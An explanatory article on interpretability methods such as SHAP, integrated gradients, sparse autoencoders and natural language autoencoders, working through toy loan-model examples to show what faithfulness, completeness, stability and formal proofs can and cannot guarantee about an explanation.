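# Interpretability Methods Without Proofs: What They Must Satisfy Before Their Explanations Can Be Trusted

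## What do interpretability methods claim, and what counts as a guarantee?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why AI models produce the outputs they do. Most current models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with internal numbers called parameters. An automatic training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. A bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans can inspect every parameter and still be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected them.

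Most methods for finding such reasons are heuristic, meaning they produce an explanation without a proof that it is correct. They rely on local approximations, sampling and specific assumptions about how to alter an input (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026). These shortcuts often work, but a wrong explanation can look just like a right one, so readers need to know exactly what an explanation claims and what evidence or proof supports it.

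### The main kinds of method

Feature attribution methods explain a single output by scoring how much each input feature (an applicant's income, a pixel, a word) contributed to it. For a neural network, the simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Plotting the gradient for every pixel of an image produces a saliency map.

A gradient can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input x, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero, although the output depends on nothing else. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves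 in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients of the network F along the way:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

LIME, a method from 2016, samples altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME's weights were heuristic and derived weights that give the scores certain provable properties. The result was SHAP, now one of the most widely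 used attribution methods.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One of the field's main objects of study is the circuit, a part of the network's computation said to be responsible for a particular behaviour. In a small language model, for example, researchers found a circuit that continues repeated text. If "D" and then "urs" occur early in a passage (as fragments of "Dursley"), one component records at "urs" that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, a second component finds that record and makes "urs" the more likely next fragment. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing the activity of chosen components with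 other values and seeing what changes.

Single neurons are poor units for this work because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites the model's activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately from few features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it does not reward features that a person can understand. A person or another model labels the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and naming what those inputs have in common. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it imitates the computation that one block of the model performs, while an SAE only reproduces the block's activations.

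The newest methods produce explanations in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes pairs of models trained without questions or reference answers. One copy of the model under study turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

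### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A toy example helps show what an attribution score means. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has high income AND (no past default OR collateral). Each of the three features is yes or no, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Three of the eight combinations lead to approval, so the average output is 3/8.

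An applicant with high income, no past default and collateral gets an output of 1, which is 5/8 above the average. SHAP divides that 5/8 among the three features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, so the expected output is 3/8. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output.

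The expected outputs are quick to find. With only high income revealed, three of the four remaining combinations lead to approval, so the expectation is 3/4. With only "no default" revealed it is 1/2, since the decision then hangs on income, and the same holds for collateral alone and for the two together. Income plus either of the others makes approval certain. The credit that a feature earns depends on when it appears, so the Shapley value averages over all six orders:

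| Order of revealing | Income | No default | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no default, collateral | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income, collateral, no default | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| No default, income, collateral | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| No default, collateral, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Collateral, income, no default | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Collateral, no default, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

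The three values add up to 11/24 + 2/24 + 2/24 = 15/24, which is the 5/8 to be explained.

The scores depend on the reference point. If we compare the applicant with one who has none of the three features, instead of with the average applicant, the same averaging gives 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others, for a total of 1. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly for the same decision.

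Real applications add two difficulties that the toy model avoids. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so 30 features have more than a billion subsets, and software has to estimate the scores from a sample. Features also tend to be related. For example, people with high incomes more often own property that can serve as collateral. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with expectations that account for these relationships, but the common ways of computing it assume that features are independent, which is true in the toy model by construction but not in a bank's files.

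### Inputs, components and algorithms

The score of 11/24 supports the claim that high income raised this applicant's output, relative to the average, more than any other input did. It doesn't support any claim about how the model arrived at the decision. Two networks could both follow the loan rule but compute it differently. Network A first checks whether the applicant has at least one of "no default" and collateral, then combines the answer with income. Network B checks income together with no default, separately checks income together with collateral, and approves if either check succeeds. The two networks give the same output for all eight applicants, so their Shapley values are also the same. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal attributions, and they call this implementation invariance. The requirement is reasonable for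 dividing credit among inputs, but it means the scores can't reveal which of the two procedures the network runs.

Identifying which components produce an output requires intervening on them, but even then the result can mislead. If an engineer disables the part of network B that checks income and collateral, the applicant with all three features still gets the loan through the other check. The disabled part would seem to do nothing, but it determines whether a high-income applicant with a past default gets the loan.

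For a claim about the algorithm to hold, the intermediate steps of the proposed procedure must also correspond to states of the network, and changing one of those states must change the output as the procedure predicts. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work at Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers Austin, and a diagram of its internal features showed a feature for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had not used the Texas step, the swap would probably have failed. The features in the diagram belonged to a transcoder standing in for parts of the model, so the evidence for the claim is strong but incomplete.

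*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to sort claims by the evidence they need. Its example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. The lowest rung covers claims that some pattern of activations predicts refusal. The second covers claims that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, at least on the prompts tested. The top rung covers claims about a single case, such as that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A label that predicts when an SAE feature is active belongs on the lowest rung, even if the label reads like a description of what the feature does.

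Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read more strongly than the method supported. Much depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

The problem is worse for explanations in English, because a fluent sentence can easily confuse what was in the input, what the model represents and why it acted. The natural language autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that such a text can still misdescribe what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites some supporting evidence from a similar system, which Chalnev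 built independently. That system's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear classifiers were better than the system at classifying the same activations.

The texts also contain errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report one that named a specific Korean chronicle when the input only concerned Korean historical records, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), summarising their results, notes that the rate of false claims about the input does not fall with training. Still, the texts are not arbitrary. Deleting true claims from them damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was noisy. In a rhyming task, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and used the difference to alter the model's activations, and the model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural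 Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's public account, advises reading the texts for themes and seeking confirmation by independent methods before fully trusting them. That seems right, because the texts are a good source of hypotheses but the reconstruction score alone does not confirm any of them.

### What a guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a precise property holds for every input in a stated domain, under stated assumptions. For example, we can prove that the loan model approves every applicant with high income and no past default. The domain is all eight combinations of the three features. Two of them have high income and no default, one with collateral and one without, and the model approves both. The proof relies on two easily overlooked assumptions, that the three features are the only inputs and that the bank runs the program that was checked.

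Researchers have built methods that prove statements of this kind for neural networks, including abductive explanations, which are the smallest possible sets of feature values that fix the output whatever the other features are. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) attributes the interest in such methods to the fragility of heuristic ones. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Checking every combination is easy for three features but infeasible for hundreds, and better algorithms only partly solve the problem. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* considers networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, which keeps exact proofs manageable. Allowing even limited interactions between features makes the exact search intractable.

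For language models, proofs so far concern narrower properties. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied whether SAEs and transcoders match the computations they stand in for. Developers usually check this by measuring the average error on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff instead fixed a number δ and sought a proof that, for every activation in a given set, no coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction is off by more than δ. The set is meant to cover the activations that arise when synonyms replace words in a given sentence. They proved a bound below 1 for an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. That bound is about as large as the changes that the synonyms caused in the model's activations.

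That proof covers only a particular set of activations. Current verification software cannot analyze a whole language model from its input onwards, so Ladner and Althoff constructed the set separately at each layer from the activations of sample sentences. The bound holds everywhere in the set, but they have not proved that replacing words in the sentence with synonyms always produces activations inside it.

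Their work also includes attacks, which are searches for an input on which an explanation fails. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed many of the SAEs' most active features. In GPT-2's worst layer, the 20 strongest features before and after the change had an overlap of only 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A successful attack proves that the overlap can fall at least this low, but another synonym might lower it further. A failed attack would have proved nothing. Part of the change may come from the language model itself, since its prediction of the next word changed for 21 per cent of these rewordings.

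### What a clean test supports

When no proof is available, an explanation can be validated empirically by testing it on sampled inputs, which supports a claim about the distribution sampled. Suppose someone proposes a simpler account of a loan model, draws 3,000 applicants at random and finds that the account and the model agree on every one. If the true disagreement rate were p, the probability of finding no disagreements would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent for p = 0.1 per cent and smaller for any higher p. The test therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

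This knowledge is enough for many purposes. It depends on the applicants being independent random draws from the population of interest, and on the account being fixed before the test. It also leaves room for errors, since a rate just under 0.1 per cent still means close to a thousand disagreements in a million applications.

Passing a test on randomly sampled inputs guarantees nothing about inputs from a different source. For example, the account "the model approves anyone with high income and no past default, and nobody else" is wrong about the toy model because it overlooks applicants with high income, a past default and collateral. When all eight combinations are equally likely, these applicants make up one in eight, and the test exposes the error almost immediately. But if they make up only one in 10,000 of a particular bank's files, a random sample of 3,000 will contain none of them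 about 74 per cent of the time, and the account will then pass. If the bank later advertises secured loans to people with past defaults, the account may often be wrong even though it passed the test.

An explanation can also be uncertain, for instance because running the method again would produce a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report a range of explanations compatible with their data. It compares reporting a single explanation to reporting a clinical trial's effect without a confidence interval.

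### What a proof leaves out

A proof removes sampling uncertainty, but only for the property it states. SHAP, a heuristic method with a theorem, is the clearest example. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods which explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The base value plus the scores must equal the output. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. The theorem is correct, but none of its conditions concerns what happens if the applicant loses one feature. In the loan example, "no default" scores 1/12, yet an applicant with all three features would still be approved if they had a default on record.

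The adding-up condition is especially weak on its own. A method could satisfy it by giving collateral the full 5/8 and the other two features nothing.

Two methods can each come with proofs and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a Shapley method on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, for the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley method assigns one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". The proofs can also need correction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others had found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and supplies new sets of conditions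 under which it is.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists for each theory which mathematical object it controls, under which assumptions, and which phenomena it leaves out. The same practice suits interpretability. Ladner and Althoff give the example of an SAE that outputs the same harmless features for every input. One could soundly prove that its explanations never change when a sentence is reworded, even though they have no connection to the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require a bound on the difference between the SAE and the model. Even an SAE that meets both requirements may have too small a dictionary to include a feature for the unsafe concept an auditor is looking for.

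## What do faithfulness, completeness and stability mean?

Researchers judge explanations mainly by three standards. A faithful explanation matches what the model actually computes, a complete one leaves nothing out, and a stable one changes little when inputs, data or settings change slightly. Each term covers several requirements, and researchers have not agreed on a common list. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups under seven headings. An earlier review used twelve headings, and some researchers count completeness as part of faithfulness.

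### Faithfulness

An explanation can convince people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call how convincing an explanation is its "plausibility" and argue that researchers should test this separately from faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights help people judge which answers to trust but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human ratings, or people's success at a task, as evidence of faithfulness.

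Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong somewhere. Critics can find a counterexample to almost any method, so a yes-or-no standard would reject almost all of them. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. In the toy loan model, for instance, the explanation that approval requires high income and no past default is wrong overall because it overlooks collateral, but it is right for every applicant who has no collateral.

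It is less clear what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests assume two models reason in the same way if they always make the same predictions. Networks A and B are a counterexample, because they follow the same loan rule by different steps. A test that only compares inputs with outputs can show that an explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour, but not that it is faithful to the model's internal steps.

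Most measures for feature attributions are of this behavioural kind. Two common ones, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply to a set R of features that an explanation names as important. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave on input x:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If R contains enough to support the output, the sufficiency score is low. If the output depended on R, the comprehensiveness score is high. For the loan applicant with high income, no past default and collateral, let removing a feature mean setting it to its unfavourable value:

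| Features named | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| No default | 1 | 0 |
| Income and no default | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that names only income gets the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score. It is faithful as a claim that the decision depended on income, but not as a claim that income was enough to produce the decision.

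A deletion test extends the idea to a whole ranking. The evaluator removes features one after another, starting with the most important, and plots the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test adds the features back in the same order, and a good ranking produces a large area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. It also notes that earlier work found such curves sensitive to the evaluator's settings.

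Deleting features also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey squares pasted over it or a loan file with no income but a large monthly mortgage payment. The model's output may fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted feature was unimportant. The Remove and Retrain procedure avoids this by training the model again on data without the supposedly important features. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may have learned to rely on other features that carry the same information.

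A low faithfulness score doesn't always mean the method is at fault. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) pairs its score with a measure of how well any sum of separate feature effects could match the model. The loan model gives 0 for income alone, 1 for income with either of the other features, and 1 for all three together. A sum that matches the model in the other cases must give 2 for all three, so no additive explanation can reproduce the model.

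### Completeness

Feature scores are complete if they add up to the output minus a baseline. The loan applicant's Shapley values do so exactly, but we can't tell from them which features are enough for approval.

Suppose a second lender uses a linear credit score that starts at −1/4 and adds 11/12 for high income, 1/6 for no past default and 1/6 for collateral. As with the first lender, the applicant with all three features gets an output of 1, the average over the eight combinations is 3/8, and the Shapley values are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. But high income and no default guarantee an output of 1 at the first lender, with or without collateral, while at the second the output drops to 5/6 if the collateral disappears. The Shapley values are identical and add up exactly in both models, even though different features suffice for an output of 1.

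A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for a behaviour. An incomplete circuit can still match the model's output. Suppose a proposed circuit for network B contains only the first of the network's two checks, the one on income and no default. Like the full network, this circuit approves the applicant with all three features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out a stricter test from earlier work on circuits. Let F measure performance, M be the model and C the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit's components, the evaluator removes K from both the circuit and the model, and the difference

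|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In the example, removing the first check leaves the circuit with nothing, so it rejects the applicant, while the network still approves through the second check. The difference is 1, which exposes the missing part. Running the whole test is rarely practical, because a circuit with 20 components has over a million subsets, and the scores also depend on how the researcher removes components. Researchers usually want a circuit to be minimal as well, with no unnecessary components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once.

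Completeness can also mean listing every condition that was necessary for the output. For the applicant with all three features, high income is the only one whose loss alone would change the decision, so naming income lists every necessary feature. But high income alone is not enough for approval. Adding no default makes the list sufficient, but it was not necessary, because the applicant also had collateral. To state every necessary condition, an explanation must include both high income and "at least one of no default and collateral". A list of scored features cannot express the second condition.

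### Stability

Anyone who claims that an explanation is stable should specify which changes it is stable to. Researchers most often study small changes to the input. One common measure is the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a small distance of the original. Evaluators usually estimate it from a sample of nearby inputs, so they may miss the worst case. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a related check, which alters the features scored as unimportant and counts how often the prediction or the explanation changes.

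Explanations can also change with the data used to produce them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained SAEs on the same language model with different text. Using chat-formatted data, they found a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to generalise when the model read ordinary web text.

Many methods rely on sampling, so two runs on the same input can give different scores if their random seeds differ. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, collect studies of how explanations vary with the seed, the number of samples and the baseline. Other studies they list vary how the model itself is trained, for example its random starting parameters or the data split.

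The analyst's choices can also change the verdict on a method. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests how well four attribution methods predict the effect of ablating SAE features. It checks separately whether the size of a score predicts the size of the effect and whether its sign predicts the direction. If the analyst tests only the features that SHAP ranks highest, SHAP's scores vary less within that group, which lowers their correlation with the effects and puts SHAP at a disadvantage to the other three methods. A random sample of 20 features avoids this bias, but it is so small that the confidence interval for the correlation covers most of the range from −1 to 1. The study therefore relies mainly on the results for all 116 features.

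A perfectly stable explanation can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words, in a toy dataset where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The explanation "this neuron detects doctors" fits every sentence and would fit any new sample from the same source, even if the neuron actually detects men. A sentence about a male teacher would reveal the mistake, but the dataset contains none.

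Conversely, a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. This is obvious where the decision changes, as for two applicants just above and just below an income threshold, but it can also happen where the output stays the same, as with min(x₁, x₂), the function on which integrated gradients and the Shapley method disagree. The output is 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), but a slight increase in x₂ would make no difference at the first point, and a slight increase in x₁ would make none at the second. Integrated gradients, again with a baseline of (0, 0), gives all the credit to x₁ at the first point and to x₂ at the second, which correctly identifies the input that limits the output. The Shapley method splits the credit equally at both points, which is more stable but hides the change.

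This example counts against another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found published tests rely on, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. An evaluator who finds an unstable explanation should first check whether the model's dependence on its inputs also changed. Theorems show that some conflicts between the standards are unavoidable.

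### How often methods and measures disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that attribution methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared. The interviewees expected the methods to agree on which features matter most, their order and the direction of their effects.

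Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network trained on seven features of each of several thousand criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and another gradient method, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

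In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Whether two explanation methods agree doesn't prove whether either is right. They may disagree because they use different baselines or are designed to answer different questions. They can agree because they share a faulty assumption, or because developers trained the model for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers control while training a model.

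Measuring faithfulness would settle such disputes if the measures agreed with each other, but they often don't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recalls a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures correlate only weakly, so that the best method on one is often the worst on another. Recent results are similar:

- *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with any of the others. The same two measures also failed to separate good methods from bad ones.
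- *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on 48 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 36 to 54 per cent across four models. Two coin tosses disagree half the time.
- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compared its new measure with infidelity, which checks whether scores predict changes in the output. The correlation was 0.12 over all results pooled together, but 0.43 when the comparison stayed within one dataset and model.

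The last result suggests that even the amount of disagreement depends on how one counts it. It also supports comparing methods within one dataset and model, because practitioners choose a method in that setting.

Disagreement between explanations or between measures leaves room for manipulation. A counterfactual explanation states a minimal change to the input that would have altered the output. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that "minimal" has many definitions, so one decision can have several valid counterfactuals. A lender could choose the one that suits it best. Researchers can also choose the measures that suit them, often without intending to. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) drew on eleven surveys and found that publications often introduce measures without declaring which property they target, and rarely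 acknowledge that measures disagree.

A modest remedy is to report the disagreement and limit each claim to the property measured. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) does this when comparing two image models. One model's explanations overlapped better with the regions people marked as relevant, but three faithfulness measures ranked the two models differently, so the paper claims only an improvement in overlap.

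### Choosing between criteria

Some of the disagreement would remain even if every measurement were exact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model that has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the average squared error of the predicted drops as infidelity and the two highest-scored features for the other criteria:

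| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 when the model receives no others.

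Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and sort them into three families. In the first, the explanation's scores should predict how the output changes. In the second, disturbing the features it names should change the output. In the third, the named features should support the output on their own, or disturbing the remaining features should leave it unchanged.

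They conclude that the criteria differ because the same explanation can be used to make different claims. Its scores can serve as predictions, as a list of features the output depended on, or as a list of features that were enough to produce the output. The evaluator should identify the claim from how the explanation is used, then choose a criterion that tests it.

Their case study is the notice in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

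Using Shapley values is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the high credit use, so a notice that lists the two largest reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

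Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place and neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Their framework helps an evaluator state what needs justifying, but it covers only criteria based on the outputs of a fixed model, so it can't distinguish network A from network B. It also gives no reason to keep a measure that is merely unreliable, as two of the measures in *DocXEval* appear to be.

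### Simplicity, precision and other virtues

An explanation can meet all three standards and still be useless. A printout of every parameter in a network, together with the code that runs it, is faithful, leaves nothing out and never varies between runs, but nobody can learn much from reading it. A standard of simplicity would exclude it. A standard of precision would exclude explanations such as "the decision depends on the applicant's file", which is true of any loan model and rules out almost nothing.

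Ayonrinde and Jaburi include both in a longer list of explanatory virtues, which they take from the philosophy of science. One motive was a case in which two research groups studied the same small task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Both accounts appeared valid, and the field had no agreed criteria for choosing between them. The list below simplifies their definitions:

| Virtue | What the explanation does |
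|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives high probability to the data observed |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions that rule out many possibilities |
| Prior probability | Fits what researchers already know |
| Descriptiveness and power | Accounts for individual observations, actual or possible |
| Co-explanation and unification | Connects several observations, beyond predicting each one separately |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction |
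| Simplicity | Uses few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts new data |
| Falsifiability | Makes predictions that a test could refute |
| Being hard to vary | Has no small edit that improves its balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define precision as the expected logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the data, if the explanation is true. An explanation that treats each of the loan model's eight decisions as equally likely to go either way gives every possible pattern of decisions a probability of 1/256, so its precision is −8 bits. The correct rule predicts one pattern with certainty and has a precision of 0, the maximum. The explanation that overlooks collateral also has a precision of 0, but it predicts the wrong pattern, so precision is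 valuable only in combination with accuracy.

Simplicity is harder to define because different measures of it can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with 10 features from a dictionary of a million, and another uses 15 features from a dictionary of a thousand. The first uses fewer features, but its description is longer. Identifying one feature takes about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million and about 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand, so the first description needs about 200 bits and the second about 150, ignoring the strength of each feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length instead of the number of active features gave researchers a principled way to choose dictionary size.

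They also argue that the virtues, including simplicity, make an explanation more likely to be true. This is the weakest part of their case when applied to trained networks, because training rewards correct outputs, and a network can produce those by a complicated procedure. For example, the explanation of the loan model that overlooks collateral is shorter than the correct rule but false. It is safer to use simplicity to choose between explanations that have done equally well on the same tests.

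An explanation must also be hard to vary. Some SAE features help to rebuild the activations but have little effect on the model's output. An explanation that includes these features fails the requirement, because a researcher could change their values freely and it would predict the output about as well as before.

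## Which guarantees are impossible for feature attributions?

People usually read attributions for a practical purpose, such as deciding which feature to change. Theorems published since 2022 show that some of these uses can't have a general guarantee, even if the software computes every score perfectly. How much this matters in practice depends on the theorems' assumptions.

### Does a positive score mean that raising the feature raises the output?

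Many readers assume that a score near zero means the feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that made this assumption. The study concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

A model with a single feature shows what can go wrong. Let the baseline be all values from 0 to 1, equally likely, and let the input be x = 0.75. Since there is only one feature, attribution completeness fixes its score as the output minus the average output. Compare two models:

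f(x) = x

g(x) = 0.25 if x is below 0.5, and 1.5 − x otherwise

Both models output 0.75 at this input, and both have an average output of 0.5 over the full range, since g averages 0.25 over the lower half and 0.75 over the upper half. The feature therefore scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both models. But raising x to 0.8 raises f to 0.8 and lowers g to 0.7.

The jump in g at 0.5 is not essential. Replacing the constant 0.25 with 3x − 0.5 keeps the average the same and makes g continuous, so a small neural network can compute it exactly.

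A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Suppose a third model outputs 0.75 when x is below 0.5, and x otherwise. Its average output is 0.75, so the feature scores 0 at x = 0.75, even though raising x raises the output as fast as it does in f.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models. One can build a misleading model by choosing any behaviour near the input, attaching a straight line outside that region, and adjusting the line's slope until the average output gives the desired score. Linearity extends the construction to inputs with many features.

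The theorem itself concerns a user who sees only the scores and must decide which of two behaviours a model has, for example whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user may apply any rule to the scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that the rule answers "rising", and let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it answers "falling". Then

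specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1, which a user can achieve by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin (½ + ½). The proof uses a pair of models like f and g, which have identical scores. The rule therefore answers "falling" with the same probability r for both, so its sensitivity is at most r and its specificity is at most 1 − r.

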